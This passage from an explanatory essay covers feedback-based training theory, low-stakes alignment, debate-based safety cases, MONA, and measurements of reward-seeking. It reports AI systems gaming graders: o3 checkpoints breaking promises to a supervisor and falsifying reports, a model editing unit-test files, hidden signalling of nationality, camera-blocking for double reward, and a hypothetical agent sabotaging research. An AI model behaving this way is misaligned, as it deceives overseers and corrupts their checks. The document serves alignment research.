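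Across 12 camera-based robot manipulation tasks, SAILOR consistently did better than clones trained on the same demonstrations. Giving the clones roughly five to ten times as many demonstrations did not close the gap, so for these tasks the missing information was hard to obtain by collecting more of the same data. However, SAILOR also uses a large number of its own attempts, which the clones don't. *Physical AI* points out that on a physical robot, such attempts take time, wear out equipment and may need a person to reset the scene.

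Jain and colleagues note that writing text needs no world model, because adding a word to a text has a known result. A language model can write several complete answers and choose the one with the highest score, but it lacks a reliable way to score them. A coding agent may also have to predict what a command will do to files and running programs before it risks running the command.

### Directions and acceptable actions

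When practice isn't enough, the overseer may still be able to give feedback that is easier to provide than an exact action. A person guiding a robot can often say "further left" without knowing how far. Older methods turned this into an exact target a small distance to the left of the robot's action, but those targets soon go out of date. Suppose the robot steers straight ahead and the overseer says "left", which the method records as 5 degrees left. Once the robot has learned to steer 20 degrees left, training on the old target pulls it back towards 5.

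Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2026), in *From Action Labels to Sets*, record a set of acceptable actions instead. "Left" means any angle to the left of straight ahead. If the robot later steers 30 degrees left and the overseer says "right", the two comments are consistent and narrow the acceptable angles to between 0 and 30 degrees left. Their method, CLIC, trains the policy to put its probability on actions that fit all the comments so far. In tests on simulated and real robots, they found it competitive with the best existing methods when the feedback was accurate, and much more robust when the feedback was noisy, partial or gave only a direction.

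How much a rough comment is worth depends on how far it moves the learner towards the best action. Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021), in *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, turn each comment into a loss for every available action. They assume that the action with the lowest such loss removes at least a share α of the learner's true excess loss. If the learner's action costs 10 points, the best costs 0 and the comment points to one that costs 6, then α is 0.4. If the learner can also fit the comments well, its total excess loss over N rounds is at most of order

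√N / α

With α = 0.4, the bound is 2.5 times as large as with perfect corrections, but the average still goes to zero. The result covers the losses of individual actions, not the effect of each action on later states.

Schmittle and colleagues tested this with a simulated toy car that drove through houses and chose among 64 short paths at each step, with programs as teachers. In a house where the car was supposed to avoid doors, the loss fell nearly to zero within 5,000 steps whether the teacher named the best path, compared two paths, or gave only hints such as "avoid doors". In the other two houses, the loss levelled off at about 20. The researchers think this happened because the teachers stopped correcting the car too early.

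Sometimes an overseer only confirms or rejects what the learner did. Sekhari and colleagues analyse this for single decisions with K possible actions. The worst-case total regret after N decisions is of order √(K N log|F|), whereas an expert who names an action and has a margin of at least m keeps it to about log|F|/m. If the overseer still only confirms or rejects actions, but the learner may also ask about one it doesn't take, the total falls to about K log|F|/m. The second yes-or-no answer helps this much because the learner no longer has to act badly to find out whether an alternative is better.

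### Feedback in words

Overseers can also explain what went wrong. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that receives comments but never sees its reward. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses about the task, each written in words. A checker tests whether each hypothesis fits the comments, and the learner gradually discards the hypotheses that don't fit.

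How quickly this works depends on what the comments reveal. Xu and colleagues measure this with the transfer eluder dimension, a version of the eluder dimension. When it is small, a few comments are enough to identify which actions earn a high reward. They compare four kinds of feedback for a solution of L steps with k possible choices at each step. The last two columns give examples with L = 20, leaving out constants.

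| Feedback on an attempt | Order of the dimension | k = 2 | k = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether all the steps are correct | kᴸ | 1,048,576 | about 10⁹⁴ |
| Which step is the first wrong one | k × L | 40 | 1,000,000 |
| What the first wrong step should have been | L | 20 | 20 |
| All the correct steps | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Locating the first mistake removes the exponential growth. When each step has only two choices, locating the mistake is nearly as useful as correcting it, because rejecting one choice leaves only the other. But when there are 50,000 choices, about the size of a language model's vocabulary, the learner needs a suggested correction. This comparison assumes the learner has no idea which choices are plausible. A pretrained model usually has some idea, so the difference between the two kinds of feedback is smaller.

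The HELiX algorithm has a total regret over N rounds of at most about N^(3/4) × √d, where d is the new dimension. The exponent can be lower, depending on the checker. At 3/4, halving the bound on average regret takes 16 times as many rounds. In practice, a language model proposes several hypotheses, works out what each would recommend and checks them against the comments. This did consistently better than ordinary step-by-step prompting in the games Battleship and Minesweeper. The theory covers tasks where each attempt is a single action, so it doesn't apply to an agent whose early commands change its later options.

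The learner must also be able to work out the reward from a hypothesis. The comments can be noisy but must be unbiased, meaning that on average the true hypothesis fits them at least as well as any other.

### When the overseer is itself a model

AI overseers change the effort of giving feedback more than they change the theory. They don't get tired, and they can label recorded attempts without feeling how a car responds. Scoring text that a student has already written may take less computation than writing a demonstration, so C can be close to 1 or below it. Corrections then have the better guarantee in any task where μ is smaller than R. Laskey and colleagues' example of a learner that gets stuck still applies, because it depends on the states the learner visits, not on who labels them.

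Asking for feedback only when the learner is uncertain works poorly if the overseer makes systematic mistakes. Suppose the overseer is a model that recommends the right one of two actions 60% of the time in one kind of state, and the wrong one 90% of the time in another. The margin between the probabilities of the two recommendations is 0.2 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. Because the query bound is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, the learner may need only one-sixteenth as many answers before it stops asking about the states where the overseer is usually wrong. Sekhari and colleagues' guarantee still holds, but it compares the learner with a noiseless expert that always takes the action the overseer recommends most often, which in those states is the wrong one.

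The looser signals have the same weakness. If a model's comments consistently point to actions no better than the learner's own, α is zero and Schmittle and colleagues' bound gives no guarantee. A consistent error also violates HELiX's requirement that comments be unbiased, because it can lead the learner to discard the true hypothesis. Xu and colleagues relax the requirement only for small errors.

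Consulting several models helps if they make different mistakes. Sekhari and colleagues extend their method to groups of experts, for example by following the majority of the confident ones. If five overseers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 94% of the time. But if they all make the same mistakes because they were trained on similar data, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and their answers give no sign of the problem.

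Even with cheap AI labels, people therefore still need to check labels that no model has flagged as doubtful. If an AI overseer is consistently wrong in 2% of states, a random sample of 150 states has about a 95% chance of including at least one of those states. If people checked only states where the overseer was unsure, 150 checks could miss them all.

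## If training converges on the feedback, is the system aligned?

A learner with zero regret does as well as its comparison policy by the standard that the feedback sets. People who use the system want it to do what they intend, which may not be the same thing. To get from low regret to alignment in this sense, a developer needs four premises:

1. The overseer's feedback is right in the states that arise.
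2. Training continues on those states for as long as the system is in use.
3. No single error is disastrous.
4. The learner does in fact reach low regret.

### Low-stakes alignment

In *Low-Stakes Alignment*, Paul Christiano (2021) calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. This rules out situations where a system could quickly corrupt its own training or seize control of resources.

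Suppose the system makes T decisions while in use. Let μ be the largest loss one decision can cause if an aligned system makes all the later ones. This is recoverability with an aligned system as the expert. Let k be the retraining delay, so that what happens at one decision can change the system's behaviour k decisions later.

By the performance difference lemma, the total shortfall is the sum of what the single decisions lose. If the overseer scores those losses correctly and the training loss is convex, online training keeps the total to the order of

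μ × k × √T

Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision goes to zero. Nobody has to predict which situations will come up, because the system trains on them as they arise.

The bound depends heavily on the retraining delay, k. With μ = 1 and k = 1, the bound over a million decisions is 1,000 points, or 0.001 per decision. With k = 1,000, it is a million points, or one point per decision. Ignoring constants, bringing the average down to 0.01 takes 10,000 decisions if k is 1 and 100 million if k is 100.

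The argument also requires a lot from the overseer, who has to assign each step a value that assumes an aligned system will finish the task. Christiano accepts that nobody can compute these values exactly, since the best decision may depend on facts that emerge only years later. He aims instead for a system that does as well as an aligned one in expectation.

### A safety case built on a regret bound

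A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. The developers train the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a judge decides which is right.

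The case rests on four claims, which correspond closely to the premises above. The first is that training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game, where neither side could gain much by changing its policy. The second is that at such an equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases. The third is that continued training keeps the error rate from drifting far above ε′ while the agent is in use. The fourth is that at that error rate, the agent can't cause unacceptable harm.

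Allowing for wrong answers adds a term to Christiano's bound:

μ × k × √T + μ × ε′ × T

If μ and k are 1 and ε′ is 0.1%, both terms are 1,000 after a million decisions. After 100 million decisions, the first is 10,000 and the second is 100,000. The learning term becomes negligible per decision, but the errors that remain at equilibrium keep adding up at the same rate.

Buhl and colleagues don't think current techniques are good enough to make this case convincing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally for departing from practice in the older safety-critical industries they borrow from. Engineers in those industries use the safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas alignment researchers have mostly used it to justify a system after development.

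### A thousand errors in a million decisions

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *Learning Theory*, part of its research agenda, that online training provides only an average-case regret bound, so individual errors could still occur. An error rate of 0.1% means about 1,000 errors in a million decisions, which may be acceptable if each one wastes a few minutes of work.

But suppose that an error would be disastrous in 100 of those million decisions, such as whether to run a command that could delete a company's only backups. If errors happen at random, there is about a 10% chance of at least one disaster. A system that gets all 100 of these decisions wrong and everything else right has an error rate of 0.01%, so it looks ten times better by that measure.

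True regret would reveal the difference because it weights each error by the loss it causes. The bound on regret is less helpful because it multiplies the error rate by μ, the worst possible loss. If one disaster can cause a loss greater than the most the system could ever gain, the bound is too large to rule out a disaster.

Buhl and colleagues therefore limit what an error can do. Their agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed time, such as 12 hours, and sends back a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre so that bad actions in different runs can't build on each other. The researchers assume the worst about every error and compare the number of errors in a run with the number needed for successful sabotage.

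How errors are spread across runs also matters. Suppose a run has 10,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1%, and sabotage takes 30 bad actions. The average run contains 10 bad actions. If errors are independent, only about one run in four million contains 30 or more. But an agent that takes 30 bad actions in every third run and none in the others has the same error rate, and it could sabotage a third of its runs.

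### An overseer who is consistently wrong

An overseer's random mistakes tend to average out during training, as they can with a noisy expert, but a learner with low regret will reproduce the consistent ones.

Suppose an overseer scores each step of a coding session. An ordinary step is worth 0.8 points and gets 0.8. The overseer gives 1 point to any step that disables a slow test, although such a step is worth nothing. In the expert's sessions, the chance to do this comes up in 2% of steps. A learner that takes every chance has an average score of 0.804 and a true value of 0.784, so the overseer's mistake does little harm. If the learner finds ways to create such chances in half of all steps, its score rises to 0.9 while its true value falls to 0.4.

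The share of states in which the feedback is wrong therefore depends on the learner as well as the overseer. An overseer who checked the scores on the expert's sessions would find mistakes in at most 2% of steps, but the rate could differ greatly in the states the trained system reaches. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a similar effect in research by AI agents, where optimisation shifts mistakes towards those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Retraining on the new states doesn't solve the problem if the same overseer judges them.

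Low stakes don't guarantee alignment either. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. AI systems could still do great damage there if people couldn't understand the steps.

### How learners can game each kind of feedback

How far a learner can exploit an overseer's mistakes depends on the kind of feedback.

| Feedback | How a learner can do well by it without doing the task | What limits the learner |
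|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | It copies the expert's mistakes but has no score to raise | The expert's level |
| Corrections | It ends up in states where the expert is easy to copy | The expert's level |
| Step scores based on roll-outs | It sets up a trick that the policy finishing the task completes | What that policy can achieve from the learner's states |
| Approval of steps, without regard to outcomes | It makes a single step look better than it is | What the overseer can recognise as useful |
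| Final judgments | It finds any sequence that passes | What the learner can find by trying |

Final judgments leave the most room for misaligned behavior, because they reward any behavior that passes. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested language models in four games, each with a different kind of loophole, such as a flawed proxy measure or a chance to tamper with the reward. During reinforcement learning, the models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

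### Models that side with their grader

Suppose one model does what its developers want and another does whatever its grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two behave identically and both have zero regret. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart.

Two copies of a model were trained on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one behaviour and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The more the two copies' behaviour differs in the grader's favour, the more "reward-seeking" the model is.

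The researchers applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty |
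|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it trained on any documents. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern. The researchers also measured harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 coding tests. On average, the model sided more with the grader as training went on, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents set two of those other parties against each other.

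This evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and the trend was weak or mixed on two of the four main coding tests. The run also included no safety training, so the figures don't describe the released model.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar effect in a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks graded by unit tests. That version had learned to edit the test files. In a test of coding style, reversing the grader's supposed preference changed its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model. The same kind of training raised the figure for a second model, Kimi K2.5, only from 2 to 15.

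A model that correctly predicts what each grader wants will score well even if training is varied to include more cases in which doing the task and pleasing the grader require different actions. In the toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. Reading a model's reasoning may not show whether it is seeking reward. OpenAI reports that by the end of such training, some reasoning about tests and graders was so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in training.

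### Approving steps without rewarding outcomes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose removing the reward for what a step leads to. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In each state s, the learner is to choose the action a with the highest value of

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

where r is the immediate reward and the approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. Ordinary reinforcement learning would instead add the rewards that the learner goes on to earn. With MONA, later rewards never affect the training of earlier steps, so the learner gains nothing by setting up a trick that pays off later. Process reward models don't have this effect by themselves, because ordinary reinforcement learning still credits early steps with later scores.

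The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning wrote correct but trivial tests, which bad programs could pass. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

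In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the application from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, while the one trained with MONA reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality.

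The training also penalized the model for mentioning nationality, but the penalty seems to have had little to do with the hidden signals. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions, and the model still hid the information.

The third setting was a small grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it saw a box go in, so an agent that blocked the camera could collect the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the released results for a neural network, the ordinary agent used this trick in 91.5% of runs and did the task as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never used the trick and did the task as intended in 99.9% of runs.

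### What MONA costs

MONA can't reliably teach a good strategy if the overseer doesn't recognise its early steps as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Top players at first thought the move was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it.

MONA can still improve on the overseer. If the approval equals the reward that would follow if the overseer finished the task, the resulting policy is at least as good as the overseer's own. AggreVaTe makes the same kind of one-step improvement, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning can keep improving after that. In early 2025, the researchers advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because developers could probably still detect and correct their reward hacking.

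The approval must also come from the overseer's prediction, not observed results. When the researchers based approval in the loan setting on what a frozen copy of the model decided, the hidden signals returned. The researchers therefore rule out automatic step labels from roll-outs, such as those in *Math-Shepherd*.

Real overseers can't give perfect approval, so Heath replaced it with trained classifiers in the grid setting. The best version showed no reward hacking but did the task as intended in only 11.9% of runs. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so short training may explain the low figure better than imperfect approval does.

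MONA doesn't prevent tricks that fit into one step, such as writing a program that just lists the test answers. The overseer has to detect them directly, which is easier if each step is small enough to judge.

### Corrections and the expert's level

With corrections, the learner copies the action the expert names rather than trying to maximize a score, so a plan that the expert would never follow gets no support at any step.

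Some ways of using expert corrections reintroduce a score to optimize. In Ross and Bagnell's example, choosing the policy that agrees most often with the expert can select the one that drives off the cliff. On-policy distillation also has such a score, the total penalty for disagreeing with the teacher, which the student can reduce by steering towards text on which they agree. Thinking Machines Lab's simplified update ignores a token's effect on later penalties, which removes this incentive much as MONA does.

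Corrections limit the learner to the expert's level. An expert may recommend a harmful step without noticing the harm, and can't teach a better method they don't know. Final judgments have no such limit, since an overseer may be able to recognise a working program without being able to write it.

### Whether the learner reaches low regret

Christiano's bound requires a convex loss, which neural networks don't have. He replies that imperfect optimisation limits both aligned and unaligned systems. The fair comparison is therefore with the best system training can find. A method is satisfactory only if we can show that an aligned system isn't much harder to find than an unaligned one.

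Buhl and colleagues' approach requires training to find an approximate equilibrium between two debaters. Algorithms can find equilibria efficiently in some simple games with a finite table of states, but debate between language models isn't one of them. A developer could observe that further training brings little improvement, but this may only mean that training has reached a poor solution, as when Laskey and colleagues' learner got stuck and stopped improving.

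All of these guarantees presume a learner whose behaviour in training shows what it can and will do.

### Help for the judge

An overseer who can't judge the system's work alone may be able to judge it with another model's help. AISI gives the example of code whose behaviour a human judge can't work out by reading it. The judge could use an AI assistant or listen to a debate in which each side has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

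Debate also saves effort because the debaters follow only one line of argument to its end. If every claim rests on five others and the argument is four levels deep, there are 625 claims at the bottom, and the judge has to decide only one of them. When both debaters are skilled, the result on that line is evidence of who would have won if the judge had considered every line.

A dishonest debater may be able to build a false argument so complicated that neither side can find the flaw. Buhl and colleagues rely on a newer form of debate meant to make this a losing strategy, but it gives useful answers only where small changes in the debaters' probability estimates don't change the outcome.

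In a 2025 review of experiments, debate had improved judges' accuracy when the debaters had information the judges lacked, but not when both had similar information. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed earlier studies in which simple methods of AI-assisted judging seemed to work. They conclude that the human judges probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. The post *Automated alignment is harder than you think* adds that existing methods, including debate, have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that may share errors.

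*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes a debate in which one side can win only with an argument that would still hold if people were wrong on a share ε of questions. A reader commented on the post that it is unclear how an experiment could measure ε, because for many important questions nobody has the right answers to compare with people's judgments.

### Limits on high-stakes use

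When one error can be disastrous, retraining afterwards comes too late. Buhl and colleagues therefore restrict their case to low-stakes uses, though they hope these could include research on making later, more dangerous systems safe.

For high-stakes uses, they suggest having the system propose several actions and checking them before it carries one out. AISI lists this as an open problem, along with how to let a system decline a task when it is unsure. Declining avoids some errors, but it keeps the system's answers to difficult cases out of the training data, where the overseer could have corrected them.

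Repeated checks are another possible safeguard. Buhl and colleagues propose holding several debates about each finished research paper and using the paper only if it passes every time. Like a majority vote among overseers, this helps only with mistakes that vary from one debate to the next.
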